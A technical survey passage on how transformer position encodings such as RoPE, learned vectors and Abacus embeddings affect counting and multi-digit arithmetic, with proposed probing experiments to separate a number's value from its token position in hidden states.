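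### Counting with different position encodings

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested how position encodings affect counting in small transformers with whole-number tokens. They trained the models on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on positions 51 to 100. In one task, a model had to continue counting from the number at the start of the sequence. In another, it received a row of identical symbols and had to give the count modulo 10 at each one. A third task mixed ten different symbols and required a separate count of each.

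The table shows accuracy beyond the training length for four-layer models, from the best of five runs.

| Position encoding | Counting on from a number | Counting modulo 10 | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Sinusoidal | 48.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 51.9% | 100% | 100% |
| RoPE | 98.9% | 11.8% | 52.5% |

Models with RoPE failed to count modulo 10 even within the training length, which is surprising because RoPE is based on rotations. They failed because the input was a row of identical symbols. The value vectors were all the same, so their weighted average was also the same, whatever the weights. RoPE changes only the weights, so the model could not tell one position from another. With a special token at the start of the sequence, models with RoPE or no position encoding could learn the task within the training length.

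Sinusoidal and learned encodings avoid the problem because they add a different vector at each position. Chang and Bisk started the position numbers at a random point in each training sequence, so a model couldn't assign a fixed answer to each position. If the row starts at position 37, the symbol at position 52 is the 16th, so the answer is 6. The last digits of the two positions are enough to calculate this, since 2 − 7 + 1 = −4, which is 6 modulo 10. In the models that succeeded, hidden states formed clusters according to the last digit of the position number.

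These clusters clearly show a period of ten tokens inside a transformer. But a learned position table has no period before training, so the period must come from the task, which was to count modulo 10. The result shows that a model's representation of position can become periodic in base ten when the training task requires it, but it gives no reason to expect the same from training on ordinary text.

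The RoPE model did well on the first task but failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. Current language models count short lists much more reliably. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion.

### Labels for digit places

With single-digit tokens, a model has to match the ones digit of one number with the ones digit of another, even though the distance between them depends on the numbers' lengths. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, supplied this information with Abacus embeddings, which are learned vectors for a digit's position within its own number. They wrote all numbers in reverse, so that the first digit is always the ones digit. The sum 347 + 5678 = 6025 then becomes 743+8765=5206:

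| Token | 7 | 4 | 3 | + | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | = | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Abacus label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The three ones digits, 7, 8 and 5, are at text positions 1, 5 and 10, but they all have label 1, so the model adds the same learned vector to each.

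A model trained only on labels up to 20 would have no learned vector for the 50th digit. During training, the labels therefore start at a random number from 1 to 100, and all numbers in a batch share the same start. If the start is 38, the digits of 743 get labels 38, 39 and 40, so short sums train the vectors that long sums will need. At test time, the labels start at 1.

After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, standard transformers with Abacus embeddings correctly added 92.9% of longer numbers, up to 100 digits long. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues also ran the same layers repeatedly and fed the input back in each time. The method worked on numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length, while the previous record was two and a half times.

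Abacus embeddings label each digit's place in its number, but they don't create periodicity in the number's value. The label vector for the ones place is the same whether the digit is 2 or 7, so it contains no information about the remainder after division by 10. That information comes from the digit token, which is the same in 7, 17 and 347 with or without a label. In a list of three-digit numbers with one separator each, the labels do repeat every four tokens, but this is a period in token position.

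The labels could still encourage periodic digit vectors indirectly. Once the columns line up, each answer digit is a sum modulo 10, which can lead a network to arrange digits in a circle. McLeish and colleagues measured accuracy, not the arrangement of the digit vectors, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Several later methods use the same idea. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives digits in the same place the same position number across the addends and the answer. It also works for sums of three numbers, where one-layer models trained on up to 40 digits solved 100-digit problems. Tao and colleagues added two vectors to every digit in their pseudorandom sequences, one for the digit's place within its number and one for the number's place in the sequence.

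*Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) instead lets position information change with the content of the text. On additions from McLeish and colleagues' dataset, its accuracy was about a fifth higher than the 26.98% of FIRE, a strong earlier encoding. Roughly two thirds of the test problems remained unsolved, so a more flexible encoding doesn't automatically replace explicit place labels.

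Place labels are hard to add after pretraining. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a range of number tasks brought large gains, but that changing its position encoding, tokenizer or number format during fine-tuning made it much worse. The paper also reports that, in small models trained from scratch, reversing the digits and padding numbers with zeros helped about equally and for largely the same reason, because both line up the digits.

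### Moving the same number

A direct way to separate position from value is to move the same number to different positions. Suppose a probe finds a circle of period 10 in a model's hidden states. If the circle represents value, 347 is at 252° at every position. If it represents token position with a period of ten tokens, moving 347 three tokens later turns its angle by 108°, and replacing it with 348 at the same position leaves the angle unchanged.

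The best version would test many numbers at many positions and take a Fourier transform along both axes:

F(k, l) = Σ h(n, p) · exp(−2πi(kn/N + lp/P)), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1 and p = 0, …, P − 1.

The hidden state for number n at position p is h(n, p), and its Fourier transform has frequency k over n and frequency l over p. A wave that depends only on value has all its power at l = 0, and one that depends only on position has all its power at k = 0. Power where both k and l are nonzero means that value and position interact. A prompt that counts upwards can't separate the effects of value and position, because the two rise together.

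A researcher can move a number by adding words before it or by changing the position indices. The added words also change the number's context, so they should vary. Changing the indices leaves the text alone, but in models with RoPE, shifting them all by the same amount has no effect, because position affects attention scores only through the distances between tokens. For these models, the researcher has to leave a gap in the indices between the earlier text and the number. The gaps should not all be multiples of 10, because a wave with a period of ten tokens would then appear to depend on the number's value.

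Researchers have shifted positions in this way, but they measured behaviour. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports how accuracy changed in 33 models when all position indices were shifted. The models used learned position vectors, RoPE or ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Two other ways of moving the whole prompt changed the accuracy of the RoPE and ALiBi models by at most 0.0003. On the number puzzle Countdown, the shift didn't change the RoPE model's outcome on any problem. This result is expected from the mathematics of RoPE, so it is weak evidence of how the model represents numbers.

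Learned position vectors are less robust. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines the errors a small transformer makes when a modular sum appears at an unfamiliar position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) used a simpler task, copying the token three places back, and trained models on sequences of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, accuracy was still 100% with RoPE but only 37% with learned vectors. Such a failure shows that a calculation depends on position, but it does not show that the number's representation has moved, because the model may be unable to find the digits.

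Chang and Bisk's clusters come closest to a result about representations, because they follow the position number when a sequence starts at a different position. But they concern counts of identical symbols, not written numbers. No published study appears to have shifted written numbers to different positions and tracked the periodic part of their hidden states.

Researchers can also remove the directions that represent position and check whether the period in value remains. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, did something similar with quantities in arithmetic problems, such as digits and carries. In 81% of 1,330 cases, they judged that a shape found for one quantity came from related ones. Their rule is strict, because it attributes a shape to related quantities unless the evidence for it grows after the removal. Still, the result is a good reason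 to test what else varied in the prompts before assigning a circle to number value.

Most existing studies of hidden states avoid the problem by presenting one number at a time in a fixed prompt. Giving each digit its own token complicates this slightly, since the last digit of 100 is one position later than the last digit of 99. That shift occurs only at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so it can't produce a period of 10.

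Researchers could also use position indices to test how models with single-digit tokens determine place value. Leaving a gap in the indices between the 3 and the 4 in 347 changes the distance from the 3 to the 7 but keeps the digits in order. If a model identifies the hundreds digit by attending exactly two positions back, a probe at the 7 should fail to recover the 3 but still recover the 4 and the 7. If the model relies on digit order, the probe should recover all three.
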